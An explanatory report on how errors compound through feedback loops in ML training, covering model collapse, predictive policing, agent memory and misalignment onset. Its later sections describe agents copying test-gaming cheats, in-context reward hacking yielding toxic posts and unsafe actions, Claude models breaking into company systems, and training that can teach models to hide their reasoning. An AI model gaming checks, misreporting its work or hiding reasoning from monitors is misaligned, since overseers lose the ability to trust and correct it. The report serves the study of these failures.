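Replacing all the data in every generation is an extreme case, because new models usually train on human data too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding each generation's output to the real data can keep the error bounded in settings where replacing the data makes the error grow.

Estimating the mean of the bell curve shows how. To keep the algebra simple, hold the variance fixed. When each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount to the expected squared error, so after k generations it is k times the first generation's error. When the batches accumulate, the k-th batch is only one part in k of the data. Its random error shifts the estimate by only 1/k as much and adds 1/k² as much squared error. The total is

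1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

times the first generation's error, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Replace the data | Accumulate the data | The same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real. The error stays bounded, but it is 163 times what it would be if all the data were real. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the disagreement comes from conflicting definitions, and that many experiments used unrealistic conditions, such as training only on synthetic data.

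Dohmatob and colleagues reported that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models or datasets don't reliably prevent it. This can happen even when the error stays bounded. Suppose 1% of the data comes from a source whose mean is wrong by 1. The combined estimate is biased by 0.01, no matter how much data there is. With 100 samples, that hardly matters, because the random error is about 0.1. With a million, the random error is only 0.001, so most of the error comes from the synthetic data and adding more data barely helps.

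### Which conditions matter

A model may also learn from other companies' models, which learn from still others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. They call a source stable if it is either real data or a model that no longer changes. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be if it had trained on the same amount of real data.

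Under their assumptions, a model that trains only on its own output collapses because nothing corrects its drift. A second model that learns from both real data and the first model also collapses, because it keeps taking in the first model's growing error. Some real data is therefore not enough if a model also learns from another model that has no connection, even an indirect one, to a stable source. But a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its teachers are stable, which is why distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can work well. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, and the researchers also ran experiments with small image datasets.

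Keeping old data doesn't always prevent collapse either. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies methods that choose which variables to use before fitting a model. It tested three of them on a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements for each of 71 observations. Each generation's model supplied the labels for the next, and the methods increasingly chose different genes from those they had chosen with the real labels. Even a final model trained on real labels then did worse, because it could no longer use the discarded genes.

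Accumulating data avoids this only if the combined labels still rank the relevant variables above the irrelevant ones and there is enough data to detect the difference. If the labels reverse that ranking, adding more samples won't correct it.

Preserving old human text also matters. Shabgahi and colleagues simulated a web that fills up with machine writing over six stages. At each stage, the newest model rewrote all the earlier text, and the researchers added one fresh portion of human text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15%. They couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. This setup is harsher than adding synthetic data to existing text, because the rewriting replaces the originals. A developer who keeps an archive of human writing is in a better position.

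Researchers have not settled whether any production model has collapsed. Shabgahi and colleagues cite an analysis that found synthetic images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. This shows that the data were contaminated, but not that the generators got worse. Leading language models have kept improving as machine-written text has spread online, which is evidence against a rapid general collapse. A gradual loss of rare facts or unusual styles could still go unnoticed, because average test scores are a poor measure of either.

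### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on another model's output can also transfer a particular trait without any loss of quality. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. In one experiment, which Xie and Hu describe, the researchers gave a model a preference for owls, either by further training or through its instructions. That model then produced data unrelated to owls, which the researchers filtered to ensure proper formatting. A copy of the original model trained on the filtered data still came to prefer owls. Code and written reasoning could also carry traits.

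The effect didn't occur when teacher and student came from different base models. A toy model with two parameters, x and y, suggests why. Its preference for owls is x + y, its unrelated outputs depend only on y, and both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both parameters to 1, so its preference is 2. A student that starts from the same parameters and copies only the unrelated outputs learns y = 1, which raises its preference to 1. In a different base model, the parameters behind those outputs may not affect the preference for owls, in which case copying the outputs wouldn't transfer it.

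Filtering examples by their meaning can't reliably prevent this, because no single example has to mention the trait. Xie and Hu warn that a student could inherit harmful traits in the same way. Using a different base model for the teacher should reduce the risk, but the student would still learn traits the data express openly. It also isn't known whether a trait persists when each student becomes the next teacher.

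### When models write their own training tasks

Some training systems use models to write tasks as well as answers. In R-Zero, one of several such systems that He and colleagues describe, one model writes questions and another tries to solve them. The question writer earns the most reward when the solver's answers are about evenly split, which keeps the questions from being too easy or too hard. But R-Zero also treats the solver's majority answer as correct, and that answer is least reliable when the vote is nearly even. Absolute Zero, which trains models on code, avoids this weakness by running the programs to get the correct results.

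More worryingly, a model that has learned to cheat could pass the habit on through the tasks it writes and the work it checks. It might write tests that are easy to pass by cheating, or accept faked results from other models. The next model would earn rewards for cheating, learn to cheat more, and write worse tasks in turn.

This remains a hypothesis. The experiments on reward hacking support one part of it by showing that tasks with loopholes can teach models to cheat. They don't show that models that cheat write more tasks with loopholes or check work more leniently. Cheating might also spread through subliminal learning between models with the same base, but the experiments described here didn't test this.

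If the loop does exist, its strength would matter more than the number of flawed tasks at the start. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of flawed tasks in each generation is 1.2 times the previous generation's share, plus 1% from new flaws. The share would rise to about 26% after ten generations. If an independent check removed a quarter of the flawed tasks each time, the amplification factor would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, and the share would level off at 7.5%. Removing half would keep it at about 1.25%. Even an imperfect check could therefore stop the growth, but a checker trained on the same tasks might miss the same loopholes and remove very few flawed tasks.

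A direct test would start with two copies of one model and train only one of them to cheat. Each copy would write and check tasks for new models, and an independent grader would measure how often those models cheat. Repeating this for several generations, with new models from the same base and from a different one, would show whether cheating becomes more common and whether it spreads only between models that share a base.

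## Predictions that change the data collected next

A model can shape its future training data without writing any of it. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will default on a loan, the bank may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. If a shop's website recommends a book, more people buy it. The next version of the model learns from records of what happened. Because the predictions influenced those events, an error can carry forward even when every record is true.

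### Patrols that create their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Police find more crime where they patrol, so the suggestions affect later records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district and has a fixed chance of finding a crime there. The other district adds nothing to the records that day.

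Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and a daily patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in either one. By chance, district A starts with 11 records and B with 10. If the patrol always goes to the district with more records, it goes to A every day. After 1,000 days, A has about 111 records and B still has 10, so the extra data make the false belief that A has more crime look better supported.

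Ensign and colleagues analyse a milder rule, in which each district's chance of a visit equals its share of the records. A district with 60% of the records then gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records, so its share does not tend to return to 50%. Luck moves the share less and less over time because each new record is a smaller part of the total. In the error recursion, the amplification factor is 1 and the fresh errors shrink, so the split settles at a random value. If each district starts with one record, every final split is equally likely. If each starts with 10, there is still a 37% chance that one of them ends up with more than 60% of the patrols.

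With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is about 52%. Its share x follows the replicator equation on average:

change in x per day = x(1 − x)·(difference in crime rates)/(number of records)

This is extremely slow because the number of records keeps growing. If each started with 10 records, x would reach 90% only after hundreds of billions of records, so in practice early luck would matter more. The change is much faster when the difference in rates is larger and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with estimated rates of drug use, and let 1% of the records expire each day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the district with more drug use, although its fair share of patrols was 56.7%.

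They correct this by discarding records in proportion to patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the program ignores 90% of the crimes that patrols discover in A and 10% of those in B. A then adds records at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times its crime rate, and B at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times its own. Whatever the current split of patrols, new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates, so the split moves towards the correct one. The method needs some patrols in both districts, so it can't help if the officer always goes to the district with more recorded crime. It also assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime everywhere.

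Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If reports reflect true crime and carry half the weight in the data, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. Real reports may have their own biases.

### Records, estimates and simulations in Oakland

The Oakland figures build on an earlier paper, *To predict and serve?* (2016), by the statistician Kristian Lum and her colleague William Isaac. The paper combined real police records, an estimate of drug use and simulated patrols. In the records, two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere in the city. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use by applying a national health survey to an artificial population with Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly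 evenly across the city.

They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of such software, on the records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from biased records alone, without feedback. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The predictions then placed more and more of the city's crime in the targeted areas. This shift occurred only in the simulation, and its speed depends on the assumed 20%. Oakland had not used the algorithm this way, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) makes clear.

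PredPol objected that it leaves drug crime out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison. She adds that the feedback result would hold even if their estimate of drug use were wrong.

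PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles, the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. But The Markup (2021), which describes that study, also analysed predictions that PredPol had delivered to police and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. Biased records could produce such differences even without a feedback loop.

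### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* gives a general condition for such loops to settle. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the data that the world produces when that model is in use. Retraining replaces θ with the parameters that have the lowest average loss on D(θ). The condition uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. Moving θ by a distance of 1 shifts the data by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to move the old data points to obtain the new ones.
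- β is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how fast its slope changes as the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, its minimum curvature. If γ is above zero, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point.

If two models are a distance of 1 apart, their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most εβ. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, this moves its lowest point by at most εβ/γ, so the two models are at most εβ/γ apart after retraining.

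The ratio εβ/γ is thus an upper limit on the amplification factor. If it is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a stable point, where further retraining changes nothing. At a ratio of 0.8, at most 11% of the original distance to that point remains after ten rounds. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam and fill it whenever the app predicts a clear road. An app that learns from each day's traffic will switch between the two forecasts forever.

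The bank's loans show how a loop can settle at an unsatisfactory point. Suppose 10% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest enough to add 0.3 points to the default rate. If the bank retrains on the defaults it sees, then

next prediction = 10% + 0.3 × current prediction

This is the error recursion with an amplification factor of 0.3, which equals εβ/γ if the loss is the squared error. Whether the first prediction is 10% or 40%, the predictions settle at 14.3%. This stable prediction matches the default rate, but it also causes 4.3 percentage points of that rate. Predicting 0% for everyone would give a lower average squared error, 0.10 instead of 0.12, because fewer people would default. *Performative Prediction* proves that, for suitable losses, the stable model is close to the model with the lowest loss if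 predictions affect the data only weakly.

A model can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about the world. If a model always sends an officer to patrol district A, all the new crime records come from A, and retraining on them doesn't change the patrols, even though half the crime is in district B.

The condition doesn't apply directly to large neural networks, because their losses aren't bowl-shaped. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without a bowl-shaped loss by changing the assumptions about how the data respond to the model. Convergence is also easier when the model doesn't affect some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if this share is α, the ratio falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If a quarter of the data is unaffected, a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.9. Real data similarly limit the errors of models trained on synthetic data.

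### Recommendations and repeated feedback

Recommender systems suggest products, videos or posts, and developers retrain them on how people respond. If the system never shows an item, the data contain no responses to it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates this process for online shops. As the cycle repeated, individual customers appeared to buy a wider range of products, but overall sales became more concentrated on a few items that were already popular. Customers' purchases became more alike under some recommenders and slightly less alike under others.

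A language model agent can be part of a similar loop without any change to its parameters. If it can see how people reacted to its last post, it can write the next one to get a stronger reaction. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls the harmful result in-context reward hacking. In one experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets for engagement, and they became more engaging but also more toxic, even when the prompt told the model to avoid toxicity. In another, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used error messages to get around obstacles in simulated tasks, and took more unsafe actions as they tried to overcome more errors. These models are now old, so the experiments are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it occurs today.

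Repeated pressure from users can have a similar effect. *Chasing the Public Score* tested 13 coding agents on 34 tasks while users pressed for a higher public score for up to 30 rounds. Twelve of the agents exploited the scoring on at least one task, and more capable agents tended to do so more.

### Mistakes in an agent's memory

Many agents save records of finished tasks and look up similar ones in later conversations. A mistake in those records can affect tasks long afterwards. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared several rules for what an agent should save. These are the success rates on two of their three tasks:

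| What the agent saved | Questions about health records | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its first examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Agents that saved every attempt did worse than agents that saved nothing new. When a new task closely resembled a saved one, the agent tended to copy the old solution, including its mistakes, and then saved the result as another example. To confirm the cause, Xiong and colleagues replaced the saved driving decisions with correct ones. The agents then did better, and the improvement grew over time for those that had saved every attempt. On the third task, detecting attacks on a network, the rule for choosing what to save made little difference.

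Agents also save general lessons from experience, and these are harder to correct. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) explains that deleting a wrong lesson may not be enough, because the lesson has already influenced the agent's actions, and an agent that later studies the records of those actions may draw the same lesson again. In the paper's alternative, the agent keeps the records but writes new advice for each task and discards it afterwards. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a Llama model succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it kept it. For a stronger Qwen model, the rates were much closer, at 96.0% and 92.7%. The paper also found that new lessons were associated with earlier ones, but this doesn't prove that the earlier lessons caused the new ones.

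A wrong memory does less harm if the agent can check it against other evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted distorted facts in an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of them remained, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

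### Shortcuts that agents copy from each other

When agents share their work, they can learn shortcuts from each other. Vaid gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Each team had a shared file of its members' earlier programs, with those that had passed the visible tests marked as accepted.

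Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Teams in which nobody had cheated may have had less tempting problems, so this comparison could exaggerate the effect of the example. But when Vaid planted a single accepted cheat in the file in controlled tests, cheating still rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

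Seeing an accepted cheat seems to show agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. The effect also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. It mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

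Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive an amplification factor for this kind of spread. Suppose each agent reads k programs that passed the tests, and a small share x of such programs are cheats. The agent then sees exactly one cheat with a probability of about kx. If seeing one leads it to cheat successfully with probability c, and agents that see none pass with probability u, the next share of cheats is about

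x·kc/u

With k = 5 and c = 0.1, the factor is 0.625 when agents pass 80% of the time, so the cheat dies out. On a harder problem that they pass only 30% of the time, the factor is 1.67 and the cheat spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments on hard problems, cheating grew as agents passed code along a chain, and comments defending the cheat became more common and more persuasive. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat on its first attempt, but copied one up to about 30% of the time after its own code had failed the tests.

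An accepted cheat can also spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The system automatically added every accepted proof, including false ones, to a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. About 24% of the agents reported the cheating, but it continued until the group had "solved" every remaining problem.

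In Vaid's experiments, when an honest agent warned its team about a cheat before the file marked it as accepted, 20% of the agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the warning came later. Vaid therefore recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests. Hu and colleagues found that code review also reduced cheating, though separate AI reviewers rejected some honest solutions too. The agents' parameters did not change in Vaid's experiments, and it is still unknown whether training later models on accepted cheats would make the cheating persist.

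## How errors appear during training, and whether they can be undone

A developer can correct an error only after noticing it, and by then training may have been strengthening it for a long time. Harmful behaviours often seem to appear suddenly, but a slow, steady change in a model's parameters can cause a sudden change in what it does.

### Steady growth that looks sudden

The replicator equation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model starts by cheating in one answer in a million, its log-odds of cheating rise by 0.04 per update, and a developer reads 100 answers at each check:

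| Updates | Answers with cheating | Chance that 100 answers include a case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 115 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 230 | 1% | 63% |
| 345 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 460 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The log-odds of the behaviour grow as much in the first 230 updates as in the next 230, but the developer will probably find no cases on the first two checks, about one on the third and about 50 on the fourth. Finding none is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, because about one time in twenty, a sample of 100 answers will contain no cases of a behaviour that occurs in 3% of answers.

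Some tests make gradual changes look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that if a score improves smoothly but a test reports only whether it has passed a threshold, the reported result jumps when the score crosses that threshold. For example, suppose a model always gives its most likely answer to a yes-or-no question. If training raises the wrong answer's probability from 49% to 51%, the model goes from always answering that question correctly to always answering it incorrectly.

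### Grokking and hidden progress

The best-studied case of hidden progress is *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to handle them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of a small network to find out what happens during the delay. The network's task was to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had memorised those pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but its accuracy on the other pairs didn't rise sharply until around epoch 10,000.

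The finished network represents each number as a rotation around a circle. Adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network does this at five frequencies w and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the five frequencies

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer, and adding five of them makes that answer stand out from the near misses.

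Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five frequencies from its output and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network's ordinary scores barely changed, but removing the frequencies made it perform worse and worse. The general rule was gradually replacing the memorised answers. The visible jump came afterwards, as the network lost the rest of its memorised answers. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, was probably the cause. It favours the rule because the rule needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked this task.

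This doesn't yet give developers a warning system. Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the jump would come, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures also may not work well on other tasks. Lin and Wang (*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, 2026) adapted them to a network that had to tell whether two numbers were both odd or both even. After thousands of epochs, one measure began to improve only about 50 epochs before the visible change, and the others gave no useful warning.

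Lin and Wang also tested interventions during the wait. They briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, then restored it and let training continue. They did this at different moments in 70 runs, producing 239,260 branches. Early in the wait, these changes had no consistent effect on when the jump came, but they could lead the network to a clearly different solution. Later, raising the weight decay reliably brought the jump forward and lowering it delayed the jump, while the solution stayed much the same. In one run, this shift came around epoch 5,000, when the network was still guessing on new examples, as it would for thousands more epochs. If harmful behaviours develop in the same way, the best time to redirect training may be before any ordinary test shows a problem.

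That condition is far from certain. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have produced grokking in other kinds of data only by starting training with greatly inflated parameters. Language models do show something similar. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) studied five grammatical patterns and found that models could handle phrases from the recent training text some time before they could handle phrases that hadn't appeared in it.

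### When emergent misalignment appears

Several studies in 2025 reported that emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow fault, begins abruptly. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), one found that models learn the internal directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Another found that the size of the updates peaked well before the behaviour changed, which would make the peak a useful early warning.

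Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual pattern in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained Qwen and Phi models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment rose by a similar amount each time the training loss halved.

They also varied how the learning rate changed over time, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less general harm. With 24 test questions, some runs seemed up to 19 points better on a 100-point scale than runs with a higher loss. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was about 4 points, so most of the apparent benefit was noise.

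Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that misalignment appears after a model has learned most of the task. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and a matching copy of each on secure code. Only two of the 12 became consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before a statistically significant difference in alignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still about as well aligned as its copy, but its alignment then fell sharply.

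Findings of a late onset and of steady growth can both be correct. A loss of 1 means the model gives the training answer a probability of 37%, a loss of 0.1 means 90%, and a loss of 0.01 means 99%. If misalignment rises linearly as the logarithm of the loss falls, it increases as much between 90% and 99% as between 37% and 90%, even though the model already seems to have nearly learned the task by then. A small early effect can also fail to reach statistical significance.

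Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the sharp transition but couldn't. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and reversed the order in other runs. The model became misaligned. The internal measures from the earlier work jumped at around step 200 of the first phase, but the jump didn't match the change in behaviour. In later phases, the measures showed only irregular waves.

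Rao and colleagues found at first that 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, after which it resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They used one model and a test of eight questions, so this doesn't rule out sharp transitions elsewhere. It does show that studies of onset or recovery need to check that the two sets of training data differ only in the way intended. They add that nobody has a smooth, well-calibrated measure of alignment, which makes it hard to tell a real jump from one produced by the scoring.

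### A surge of errors behind a rising success rate

In ordinary training runs, a visible error can also grow while developers track the wrong metric. In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. After imitating a stronger model, it succeeded in 14 of 100 test episodes. They then gave it 64 rounds of reinforcement learning and tested it after each round.

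In rounds 11 to 20, fewer than five test episodes in 100 involved runtime errors, meaning programs that crashed. The number rose sharply from round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 in rounds 24 to 32. Overall success kept rising until round 26, presumably because other failures were becoming rarer, then fell from 40 to 34. Anyone tracking only the success rate would have missed the problem for about six rounds, but Dai and colleagues also counted each type of failure, and their count of runtime errors had risen from the start.

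Two of the loops described earlier operated together. Within an episode, each crash left an error message in the model's context, and the model was then more likely to write another faulty program. Across updates, an episode that succeeded after several crashes still earned a high reward, so training reinforced the faulty programs along with the success.

The reward already included a penalty for crashes. A success earned 1 − 0.05k, where k is the number of program blocks that crashed, and most failures earned −0.05k. But each update used an attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the mean of its group of eight attempts, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt succeeds and seven fail without crashing, the success gets an advantage of 2.47 whether it had three crashes or none, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. The penalty matters more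 once successes are common. In a group with three clean successes, three successes with three crashes each and two clean failures, each clean success gets an advantage of 0.71 and each success with crashes gets 0.36.

By round 64, runtime errors had fallen to 14 per 100 and successes had risen to 84. Dai and colleagues credit the penalty and some safeguards, such as ending a training episode after four crashes. But all of these had been in place since the first round, including the ten or more rounds when the errors persisted, so no new fix explains the recovery. The penalty may have had more effect as successes became more common, but the cause is unknown because there was only one run and no comparison without the safeguards.

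### Catching an error while it grows

Dai and colleagues caught the surge because they ran the same tests on every checkpoint and sorted the failures. Such tests find only behaviour that they give a model a chance to show. After Claude models got into real companies' systems, Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

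A second safeguard is a grader that training never uses. If a model has learned only how to score well with its usual grader, its score from the separate grader may reveal this. This protection weakens when developers use the held-out test to make choices. Dai and colleagues kept their 100 test episodes out of training but reported the checkpoint that scored best on them, so the 84 probably slightly overstates the model's performance.

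Developers can also trace a behaviour back to the examples that taught it. From the update rule, one training step on example A changes the loss on another output B by approximately

−η·(∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where the dot product measures how far the two slopes point the same way. If B is a bad answer and the result is strongly negative, A made that answer more likely. Adding up these estimates over saved checkpoints gives a rough ranking of the training examples. The estimate holds only for small steps, and it is less useful when thousands of examples each contribute a little.

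A model's output sometimes shows where in training an error came from. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that developers noticed a model in training addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They traced this to other training environments whose instructions did mention one.

Reading transcripts is the most direct check, but there are far too many for people to read. When Anthropic searched for break-ins in July 2026, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident there, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

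Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automatic monitors as false alarms. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

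Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. This can teach a model to hide what it is really doing, which makes its transcripts less useful as evidence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for this, and speculates that reading exactly what the graders received in 100 random samples would probably have caught a fault that affected 8% of environments. There is a 99.98% chance that 100 samples would include at least one faulty case, but the reader would still have to know what to look for.

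### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The surest way to undo an update is to restore the parameters from before it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had learned to write notes to imaginary reviewers and to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

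After a rollback, the developer also has to correct the rewards, or the error will return. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the developer notices cheating when it reaches 1% and goes back 60 updates. The rate is then about 0.09%, too low for most tests to detect, but with the same rewards it will be back at 1% after another 60 updates. A rollback also discards all the useful learning since the checkpoint, so more is lost the longer an error goes unnoticed.

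If the harm comes late, developers can stop training before it starts. In five of Schreiber and Goldstein's seven misaligned runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The other two kept 75% and 87%. Outside researchers can't access GPT-4o's checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping worked less often (67% of cases) when the models trained on bad medical advice, and the researchers found that misbehaviour is harder to separate from the task when the two are closely related.

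Stopping early has a cost of its own. It would have left Nanda and colleagues' network with memorised answers and no general rule.

### When early learning outweighs later data

Without a suitable checkpoint, developers have to train the error away, which can take longer than learning it did. Suppose a model cheats on 99% of its answers and training continues for another 230 updates. The model's behaviour hardly changes, but the log-odds of cheating triple, and only one answer in a million is honest. If the developer then corrects the reward and the log-odds fall by 0.04 per update, cheating will take 230 updates to fall back to 99%, and 345 in total to reach 50%.

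Reinforcement learning could take much longer than this, since a model that gives an honest answer once in a million attempts will almost never be rewarded for one. Supervised training avoids this problem when the training data contain honest answers.

In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a related problem they called the primacy bias. A reinforcement learning agent can fit its earliest experience so closely that it learns poorly from everything afterwards. To counter this, they periodically reset part of the network but kept the stored experience so that the reset network could learn from it again. Early training had a milder influence on Brown and Young's maze agents, which still favoured their first goals after training on new ones.

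Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. According to Rao and colleagues, Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is widespread in networks that learn one task after another, and proposed continually resetting some of the network to random values. Other work links the loss to units that have stopped responding and to parameters that have grown too large. A model in this condition might not respond to corrective training. Too much plasticity is also a problem, because later training can easily overwrite good behaviour.

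### Whether retraining removes a behaviour or hides it

A model that no longer misbehaves in tests may still misbehave under other conditions. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of inoculation prompting, which means permitting the bad behaviour during training. In that study, the method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but prompts aimed at the behaviour brought much of it back.

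They found that early stopping can have the same weakness. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its copy trained on secure code. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B, which had also passed the ordinary tests, behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. At least in that model, the tendency had formed before the ordinary tests could detect it.

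Researchers could test whether a behaviour has been removed or only hidden by teaching it again and seeing whether the model learns it faster than a model that never had it. Rao and colleagues' cycles come close to this test. After they matched the answer lengths, safe training gave no lasting protection against a second round of risky advice. They also cite evidence that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pre-training.

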